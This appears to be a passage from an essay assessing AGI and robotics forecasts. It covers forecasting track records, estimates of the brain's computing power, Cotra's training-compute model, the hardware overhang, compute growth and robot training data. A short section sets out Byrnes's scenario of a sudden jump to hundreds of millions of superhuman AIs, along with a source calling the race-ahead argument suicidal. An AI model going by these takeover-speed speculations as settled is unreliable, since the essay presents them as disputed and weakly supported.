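In software, the opposite error of underestimating progress has become common. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared about 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Many of the forecasts came from a panel that answers monthly surveys, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Todd was on the panel and scored his own forecasts too.

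| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
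| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that many readers thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

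Mathematics produced the largest error. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the equivalent figure from the 2023 survey as 27 years, or about 2050, so researchers had pushed the date back by about four years. Less than two years after the later survey, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

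Todd's result isn't due to his selection. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes another survey, with 421 respondents, that was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median forecast made before the announcement for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024.

But the five misses are closer to one large error than to five independent ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, and many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. The new pace continued, so all the forecasts that depended on it failed. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. None of the measures in the table involves a robot.

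The boldest software forecasts still tend to come too early. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger tracks the predictions it considers loudest, and it had settled five by September 2026. Only one came true, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. This fits with Todd's review, since four of the five had deadlines in 2025 and a forecast that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

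The fifth forecast was about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why they didn't. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and Hinton had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans. The profession is still growing, even though American regulators have, by his count, approved about a hundred AI systems that interpret scans.

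### Physical and cognitive milestones in expert surveys

Surveys avoid the problem of famous quotations because respondents answer questions from a shared list. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers random subsets of a long list of questions, including when AI would first manage particular tasks. When Levermore (2023) checked the answers about narrow tasks, ten milestones had happened, and the researchers had expected nine by then.

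He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each milestone and the outcome, counted as 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to take two-thirds as long. They did only a little better than a constant 50%, but up to 2023 they had no strong bias toward expecting milestones too early or too late.

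That average doesn't show a difference between mental and physical tasks. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and language models could do it by 2023. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop employee by about 2022. No robot could do so then, and when Physical Intelligence's π0 folded laundry in 2024, it was much slower than a person. Their date for truck driving, 2027, hasn't passed. One robot folding shirts is weak evidence on its own, but Brooks's predictions about care and delivery robots support the same conclusion.

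Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. But the respondents were far too pessimistic about mathematics, perhaps partly because of who answers these surveys. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey invited people who had published at leading conferences and in one journal, where the most advanced AI companies now publish less, so their staff were probably under-represented.

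### Does the record show that the current forecasts will fail?

AGI doesn't exist yet, so every forecast of it whose deadline has passed must have failed. That makes the record of failure weaker evidence against newer forecasts than it looks. In 1996, every expired forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match had also failed, and Deep Blue did it the next year. Past failures show that people can't predict the date of such an event well, but they don't show that it is far away.

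People also remember the most spectacular failed forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no dates. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% correctly thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes from this survey that researchers didn't simply keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years. Some early doubters also had good reasons. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the time, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely correct. However, *AI prediction case study 2* points out that computer scientists then had few grounds for trusting an outsider, and that most outsiders' predictions are wrong.

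This doesn't make today's most publicized forecasts more credible. Simon's boldest sentence became famous because it was startling, and Musk's boldest claims now spread for the same reason. The right comparison for any forecast that spreads this way is the poor record of earlier startling forecasts.

Conditions have also changed since the early failures, most obviously in computing power. Minsky speculated in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Investment has also grown enormously. Muehlhauser cites an estimate by the AI researcher Stuart Russell that industry had probably invested more in AI in about five years than governments had since the field began. Forecasters now get feedback sooner, too. Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts predict badly when nobody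 can check their guesses for decades, but a forecast about a benchmark can be proved wrong within months. Todd says his benchmark forecasts improved after he corrected his early mistakes.

A change in conditions matters only if it removes the cause of the earlier failures. Early software forecasts failed largely because a program that was good at one task, such as chess, was useless at others. A single general-purpose model now writes essays, programs and proofs, so this cause has mostly gone. Robot forecasts failed for other reasons, including clumsy hands, cluttered homes and the difficulty of working without human intervention. Faster chips and more money help with these problems but have not yet removed them.

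The direction of the errors therefore matters more than their number. Predicted dates for general-purpose robots and robotaxis have nearly always been too early, and even Brooks, whom many readers considered a pessimist in 2018, was too optimistic about some machines. The main exception to this pattern is Waymo's robotaxi service, if a service that uses remote help counts. Recent forecasts of when software would gain new abilities have mostly been too late, but forecasts of when it would replace whole professions have been too early. The lack of household robots is thus poor evidence against a sudden AGI, and AI's success with famous mathematics problems is poor evidence that household robots will arrive soon.

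If a merger forecast for 2036 took twice as long as predicted, a small error compared with that of the chess prediction, it would happen in about 2046. This correction assumes that robots keep improving as they did when the old forecasts failed. It would be too large if general-purpose models took over most of robot control, because advances in robotics might then start to come earlier than forecast, as those in software did.

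## Whether computers as powerful as a brain are enough

Moravec and Kurzweil dated human-level AI mainly by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware. They argued that the brain does a finite amount of calculation, that cheap machines will match it by a predictable date, and that intelligence will follow soon after. Few scientists dispute that the brain's work is finite, and a computer small enough to fit inside a robot now exceeds the lower estimates of the brain's computing power. But hardware that fast existed for years before capable general-purpose models did, because making an intelligent program takes far more calculation than running one.

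### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would have enough power to match the human brain in the 2020s. He thought price mattered because nobody would devote a $20 million supercomputer to work that any person can do, and he suggested that a machine "brain" would make economic sense at about $1,000.

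To convert nerve tissue into computing power, he used the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that did similar work. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) printed a later version of his sum:

1. The retina detects edges or motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
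2. An efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions a second.
3. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much.
4. Matching the brain therefore takes about 75 trillion instructions a second. Moravec rounded this to 100 trillion, or 10¹⁴ (a 1 followed by 14 zeros).

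Scaling by weight is the weakest step, since it assumes that a gram of brain does as much calculation as a gram of retina. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion, a tenth as much. His later estimate allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed instead that efficient programs could imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

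He used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would sound just as plausible, so the comparison is weak evidence for his estimate.

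### Why the estimates differ so much

Kurzweil also arrived at about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, but used a range of up to 10¹⁶ to be conservative, according to *About The Author*, a page on How to Create Mind, the website for one of his books. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he gave 2×10¹⁶, twice the top of that range.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

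| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by size | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil | Brain regions and a model of thinking | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, main range | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, alternative | Neural networks that imitate the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |

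*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's own summary, explains how he reached his main range. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second in total.

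The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. The clearest example is the retina, which does more than Moravec assumed, including anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least ten thousand times his figure, though the task may require far fewer. Scaling from the retina to the brain multiplies the estimate by a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use.

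This uncertainty has a large effect on the date. The top of Carlsmith's main range is 10,000 times the bottom, or about 13 doublings. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, the compute that a fixed sum buys will take about 33 years to rise from the bottom of the range to the top.

### A robot's computer in 2026

Jetson Thor, a computer that the chipmaker Nvidia sells to go inside robots, started at $3,499 when it launched in August 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Launches Jetson Thor with 7.5x AI Compute Increase*. Its top speed is 2,070 trillion operations a second, using at most 130 watts, according to Maheshwari (2025) in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*. That is 20 times Moravec's estimate for the brain and twice Carlsmith's best guess, but a fiftieth of the top of Carlsmith's main range.

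These counts aren't strictly comparable. One of Moravec's instructions might add two ten-digit numbers. Thor's headline figure counts operations on four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, and it applies only when half of a model's parameters are zeros that the chip can skip. Without skipping, Thor performs 1,035 trillion operations per second on four-bit numbers and 517 trillion on eight-bit numbers. Low precision is a sensible choice because trained models often work well with it, but the way of counting alone changes Thor's figure by a factor of four.

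Operations per second also don't measure memory. Moravec estimated that the brain stores about 100 trillion bytes, one for each synapse, or about 800 times Thor's 128 billion. Kurzweil thought 20 billion bytes would be enough, and Thor has about six times that.

Thor can read its memory at only 273 billion bytes a second, so reading all of it once takes nearly half a second. A language model's parameters have to be read again for each new fragment of text, which is largely why a model with 70 billion parameters produces only about 13 fragments a second on Thor, while one with 8 billion produces about 150. Thor's memory easily holds a small robot policy such as π0 but is too small for a very large general-purpose model.

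### Why intelligence did not follow automatically

If Moravec's figure is right, computers matched the brain long ago. In the mid-2010s, AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* considered when brain-equivalent hardware would cost $100 an hour, a price at which it could compete with well-paid people. By Moravec's estimate that had already happened, and by Kurzweil's it was about four years away. By 2020, as Carlsmith points out, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the Fugaku supercomputer could do 4×10¹⁷. But no program existed that could give either machine the general abilities of an office clerk.

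Moravec wrote in Scientific American that if he was wrong, robots would still lack some human or animal skills even after their computers could match a whole brain. He expected the first of his predicted generations of robots to manage almost any simple chore with 20,000 million instructions a second. Even at its eight-bit speed, Thor does about 25,000 times as many operations, and no robot can yet do most chores in an unfamiliar home. Moravec thought such a failure might reveal some fundamental ability that computers lack. A simpler explanation is that nobody has made the right software yet, and faster hardware in the robot doesn't produce it.

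In machine learning, training produces the software. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec partly foresaw this when he suggested that supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would do the learning and that manufacturers would copy the results into each robot. But he greatly underestimated how much computation training would take. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. A supercomputer a thousand times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain would need about 160 years to do that many.

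Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*). He expected the software to come from studying the brain with better and better scanners, but it came mostly from training ever larger models on text and images. Kurzweil and Moravec were therefore right that AI would depend heavily on compute, but the total compute used in training mattered more than the speed of the computer that ran the trained model.

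### Cotra's forecast from training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, reworked the hardware argument by asking when a developer could afford to train a model that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first used several comparisons with biology to estimate how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods. Epoch AI gives her median estimate for each comparison and the weight she gave that comparison.

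| Comparison | Operations for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A person's brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
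| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all of these were far too low. Feedback here means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. If a model has to run a company for a year before anyone can judge it, testing each change requires a year's worth of computation.

Cotra then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would spend. She estimated an 8% chance of such a model before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050, and gave 2050 as her median.

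Cotra's lowest estimate is the easiest to test. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. Training Google's language model PaLM took 2.5×10²⁴ operations in 2022, and training Grok 4 took 500 times as many as the brain does. Neither model is AGI, so matching a person's lifetime of calculation wasn't enough. Cotra had allowed for this by raising the figure to 10²⁸, because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of her evidence about the efficiency of 2020's methods, such as comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, had little to do with how well algorithms learned that year.

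In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's projections with what had happened. She was about right on spending and the price of chips, so she more or less predicted the huge construction of data centres. Her large mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks. She had acknowledged spending the least time on this part of the model.

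Her mistake, together with smaller errors in the same direction, had a large effect. Effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation with how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date still depends on the biological comparisons, which nobody can check until someone builds AGI.

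### The hardware overhang

Ample hardware could also make AGI arrive suddenly. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software. If a human-level program needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its developer has 100,000 chips of that speed with enough memory, the developer can run 100,000 copies as soon as the program works. If the software comes before the hardware is cheap, the first human-level AI will instead be expensive and rare.

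Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes a modern version of the case. He thinks language models will never reach AGI, but that a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's will. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip would then be about enough to train and run a human-level AI. Turning an unimpressive prototype into an AI far more capable than people might take 30 person-years of work or less. He expects the world to have enough chips by then for hundreds of millions of these AIs. His main evidence is that the brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and computers. This shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding it.

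The usual reply, that developers already use all the compute they can afford, doesn't answer Byrnes, because a company can switch a busy chip from an old model to a better one. It is a good answer to the idea that a large stock of computers sits idle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

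A better objection is that a slightly worse version of the new algorithm would run on the same chips slightly earlier, so weaker versions would appear first. Byrnes would answer that the interval could be very short, since a team of 360 people can do 30 person-years of work in a month. The disagreement is about how long the interval would be, and Byrnes bases his estimate on his views about how the brain works. The record since 2020 gives his estimate little support. Astral Codex Ten found that AI had improved in fairly predictable steps as compute grew, with no change of method as radical as the one Byrnes expects.

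Byrnes also considers the objection that if such a powerful algorithm existed, someone would already have found it. He answers that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The delay supports his argument that a hard idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but existing AI may now help researchers find the algorithm he has in mind.

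Some people once concluded from the overhang argument that developers should advance AI quickly, so that the best systems would always need most of the world's computers and no unused computing power would build up. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this as suicidal because nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.

### How long compute can keep growing

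The compute used to train the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Over ten years, fivefold growth multiplies compute by about 10 million, and 2.5-fold growth by about 10,000.

Developers have covered part of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, or possibly as late as 2029. The leading companies have also increased their share of the world's chips. Others still hold much of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI expects that the leading companies may hold a much larger share within a few years. After that,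 their compute can't keep growing much faster than chip production.

Chip production could speed up, but capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. If it doubled every year, it would roughly equal the American economy in five years. Electricity is another constraint. Unless chips become more efficient, five times as many operations need five times as much energy, and new power stations and grid connections take years to build.

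Slower growth in hardware wouldn't stop AI from improving. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year while algorithms kept tripling in efficiency, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips could also slow software progress.

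## Why handling objects has been harder than reasoning

In 1988, Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. It still describes AI well, since AI models now prove famous theorems while robots can't do most chores in an unfamiliar home. If physical skill is inherently hard for machines, ten years may be too short for AI and robotics to merge. But if robots have only lacked training data, companies can pay for more of it.

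### Evolution or missing data

Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make their brains extremely good at these skills. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he suspected it only seems difficult because people are still bad at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that a skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain why it is hard to automate. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks the skill must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Evolution can't have stored the skill itself, because the genome holds a few hundred megabytes, too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. It could only improve the body,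 the senses and the way the brain learns, so that a child learns to grasp from little experience. Erdil also says people misjudge difficulty because they call a skill easy when nearly everyone is about equally good at it. People differ far less at picking up a cup than mathematicians do at mathematics, so grasping seems easier.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it shouldn't be used to predict what AI will do next. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers ignore those that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to support the paradox. Narayanan also points to computer vision, which was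 once a standard example of a skill machines couldn't learn. Around 2012, researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips, and object recognition improved dramatically, although most of the ideas behind it dated from the 1980s.

He is right that the paradox is not a law and can't be used to predict when robots will become skilful. But neglect doesn't explain why handling objects has taken so long. Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that a computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks by 1961 and that researchers and factory engineers have worked on the problem ever since.

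A shortage of data is a better explanation. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions on how to move your arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can put it into words. This fits the evolutionary explanation. Evolution enabled people to learn to handle objects from little experience. Machines need a lot of it, and the internet contains hardly any in a usable form.

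### The 100,000-year data gap

In the 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, estimated the size of the shortage. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large language-and-image model. Robots need recordings that pair video with the commands sent to the motors, and the largest such dataset then contained about one year. At one year of data per year, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much. Goldberg used this figure to show that developers need much faster ways to collect data, not to forecast when robots would be ready. He expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually.

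A large fleet would change the sum completely:

- 100,000 years × 8,760 hours = 876 million hours
- 10,000 robots × 16 hours a day × 365 days = about 58 million hours a year, so the fleet needs 15 years
- 100,000 robots record about 584 million hours a year, so they need 18 months

If people teleoperate the robots, the smaller fleet would need 20,000 operators a day on eight-hour shifts. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, all 876 million hours would cost about $9 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Robots, buildings and supervisors would add a great deal to that, but the AI industry could afford it. Finding enough different tasks for the robots would be harder.

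Goldberg would rather have robots record data while doing commercial work. Ambi's sorting machines, which combine learned models with conventional engineering, gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. However, nearly all of that data is about parcels. A general-purpose robot needs recordings of many kinds of work, and no general-purpose robots are doing that work yet.

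Estimates of how much data already exists conflict. In Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), Wang Xiaogang, chairman of the Chinese company ACE Robotics, said in August that the whole industry had accumulated roughly 100,000 hours. That is about 0.01% of Goldberg's total, and it can't include all the data, because Ambi's 22 years alone come to about 193,000 hours. The American company Generalist had announced more than 500,000 hours by April, and in June Robot Today's *Founder of "Daxiao Robotics," which raised hundreds of millions, reveals divisions* put ACE's dataset at over a million. Wang may have been counting only recordings from robots, since Generalist and ACE rely heavily on people who wear sensors while they work. He expects this method to give ACE tens of millions of hours within two years, but even 30 million would be only about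 3% of Goldberg's 876 million.

There is little reason to think that an hour of robot data is as useful as an hour of text, though all these comparisons depend on that assumption. An hour of reading covers perhaps 15,000 words, which a writer chose to convey meaning. An hour from a robot contains far more numbers, but each camera image is almost the same as the one before, and the hundredth recording of a towel adds little to the first 99. The startup Asimov sets its cleaning prices accordingly. Hindustan Times reported that the company cleans a customer's home free for the first three hours, while the cleaner wears sensors, but charges for later visits, when there is less to learn. A fleet of robots that repeats a few jobs could therefore record 876 million hours and still not have enough variety.

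On the other hand, robots may need far fewer hours than language models did. Many robot policies start from a model already trained to recognise teapots and identify their use. People also learn from far less experience. A ten-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 58,000 hours, or one 15,000th of Goldberg's 876 million. No existing training method is as efficient as a child's learning, but the comparison shows that Goldberg's figure isn't a minimum. It reflects how much data one kind of AI was trained on, and a robot might need much more or much less.

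### Brooks's argument from touch

Brooks thinks the data is the wrong kind, in which case more of it won't help. He mainly criticizes the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla, which said in 2025 that they would train their robots on video of people using their hands.

Brooks concludes that robots will need a better sense of touch than any laboratory has built. He notes that the human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Other nerve endings sense skin stretching and muscle tension. In a video from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match and takes four times as long.

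The video supports a weaker conclusion, since the woman did light the match. But she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, so the video doesn't show that sight alone is enough either. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks and shared his doubts, unintentionally provided a better test. In September 2025 he published 15 household challenges for humanoids, intending them to require better hands and senses than robots had. Within months a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American. It spread peanut butter and turned a key in a lock, which Holson had expected to require force sensing, but the robot had no force sensors. Its wrist cameras were close enough to show the rubber fingertips and the object squashing, and the policy inferred the force from those images.

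Physical Intelligence trained its π0.6 model further for each task, usually on less than nine hours of new data. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. An ordinary language-and-image model given the same further training never completed a task and got only 9% of the way. The earlier robot data was therefore essential, even though it contained no measurements of touch. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. But he warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take ten times as much data.

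Brooks also argues that when machine learning worked for speech, images and text, people already knew which parts of the signal mattered. Speech recognition succeeded after engineers had cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands. Image recognition used networks designed to treat a cat in one corner of a picture like a cat in another, and language models receive text already split into fragments of words. People knew what mattered largely because they had spent decades or centuries recording sound, pictures and writing for other people. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and replay it later, so Brooks doubts that anyone knows what to give the learning system.

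Wrist cameras partly avoid this problem by turning touch into pictures, which engineers know how to process. They work less well with hard objects, which barely deform, and they can't help a robot find a key in a pocket. Holson says nobody knows yet how robots will do that.

Methods of recording people's movements differ in how much they capture about touch. Ordinary video shows where hands go but not how hard they press, and Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to extract precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. Teleoperators can record a robot's joint angles exactly, but they usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so they work slowly. Generalist gives people wearable pincers that record video and small movements, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Wearers can feel an object resist and adjust to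 it, so their movements contain some information about touch even where no sensor measures it. Researchers at MIT attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove, so the sensors record touch directly as the person moves the hand.

The recent results refute the idea that robots need a sense of touch to succeed at least once at most household tasks. Brooks has a stronger case that robots won't soon match human hands. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human ones, which can find a single grain of sand. Stocking shelves and packing boxes don't require that much sensitivity. But a lack of touch may still make robots slower and more error-prone, and errors matter a great deal when a robot repeats a job hundreds of times a day.

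### Why simulation produces acrobats

Developers can also create data in simulation. A physics program calculates how a virtual robot moves as the policy tries out movements, and training strengthens those that score well, for instance by landing the robot on its feet. Thousands of copies can practise at once without breaking, and developers pay only for the computer time.

This has produced humanoids that do backflips and kung fu, but speakers at a conference warned that many of these robots still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water (Fortune, 2025). Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A backflip depends mainly on the robot's own weight, joints and motors, which its makers know precisely, and on brief contact with a flat floor. The robot can therefore perform the routine without vision, but the routine can fail if a kerb or a small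 child is in the way. Engineers can add hazards such as random kerbs to the simulation, but only those they think of.

Handling is much harder to simulate because the result depends on the object as well as the robot. Goldberg explains that soft materials deform slightly, edges touch and separate, and friction varies with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a grip learned in a simulation that looks perfect can still fail in practice.

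A world model replaces the hand-written physics with a neural network trained on recordings. It takes a camera image and a proposed movement and predicts the images that would follow, so a policy can practise inside the predicted video. The scenes can be as messy as the recordings, and engineers don't have to model each object. Wayve and Waymo already train self-driving cars this way. ACE's Kairos and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 combine image understanding, prediction and the choice of movements in one system, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ACE Robotics' Kairos world model leads four global embodied-intelligence benchmarks*. Kairos has only 4 billion parameters and can predict several minutes ahead.

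World models can make a given amount of real data go further, but they can't yet replace it, because they are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. Video also contains no direct measurement of weight or friction, so a world model may predict that a glass stays in a hand when a real one would slip. Ordinary simulators have the same weakness.

### Do robot models improve with more data?

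The best evidence that real data works comes from Generalist. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. To measure the effect of data, the researchers trained versions of the model on different amounts of it, trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks, and checked how well it predicted the next movement in recordings it had not seen. The error followed a power law:

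error = (C ÷ amount of data)^α

C and α are constants that the researchers fitted for each set of tasks. Under this rule, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Progress is therefore predictable, but each further improvement takes more data than the last. If α were 0.2, for example, halving the error would take 32 times as much data. Model size mattered too, since a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving while versions with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. More data also raised success rates on real robots. But the researchers found that the data's quality and variety mattered more than its volume, which is another reason to distrust a target given only in hours.

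Generalist released its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026. The company trained it on more than 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices, then on about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist compared GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a model that had no general training.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
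| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

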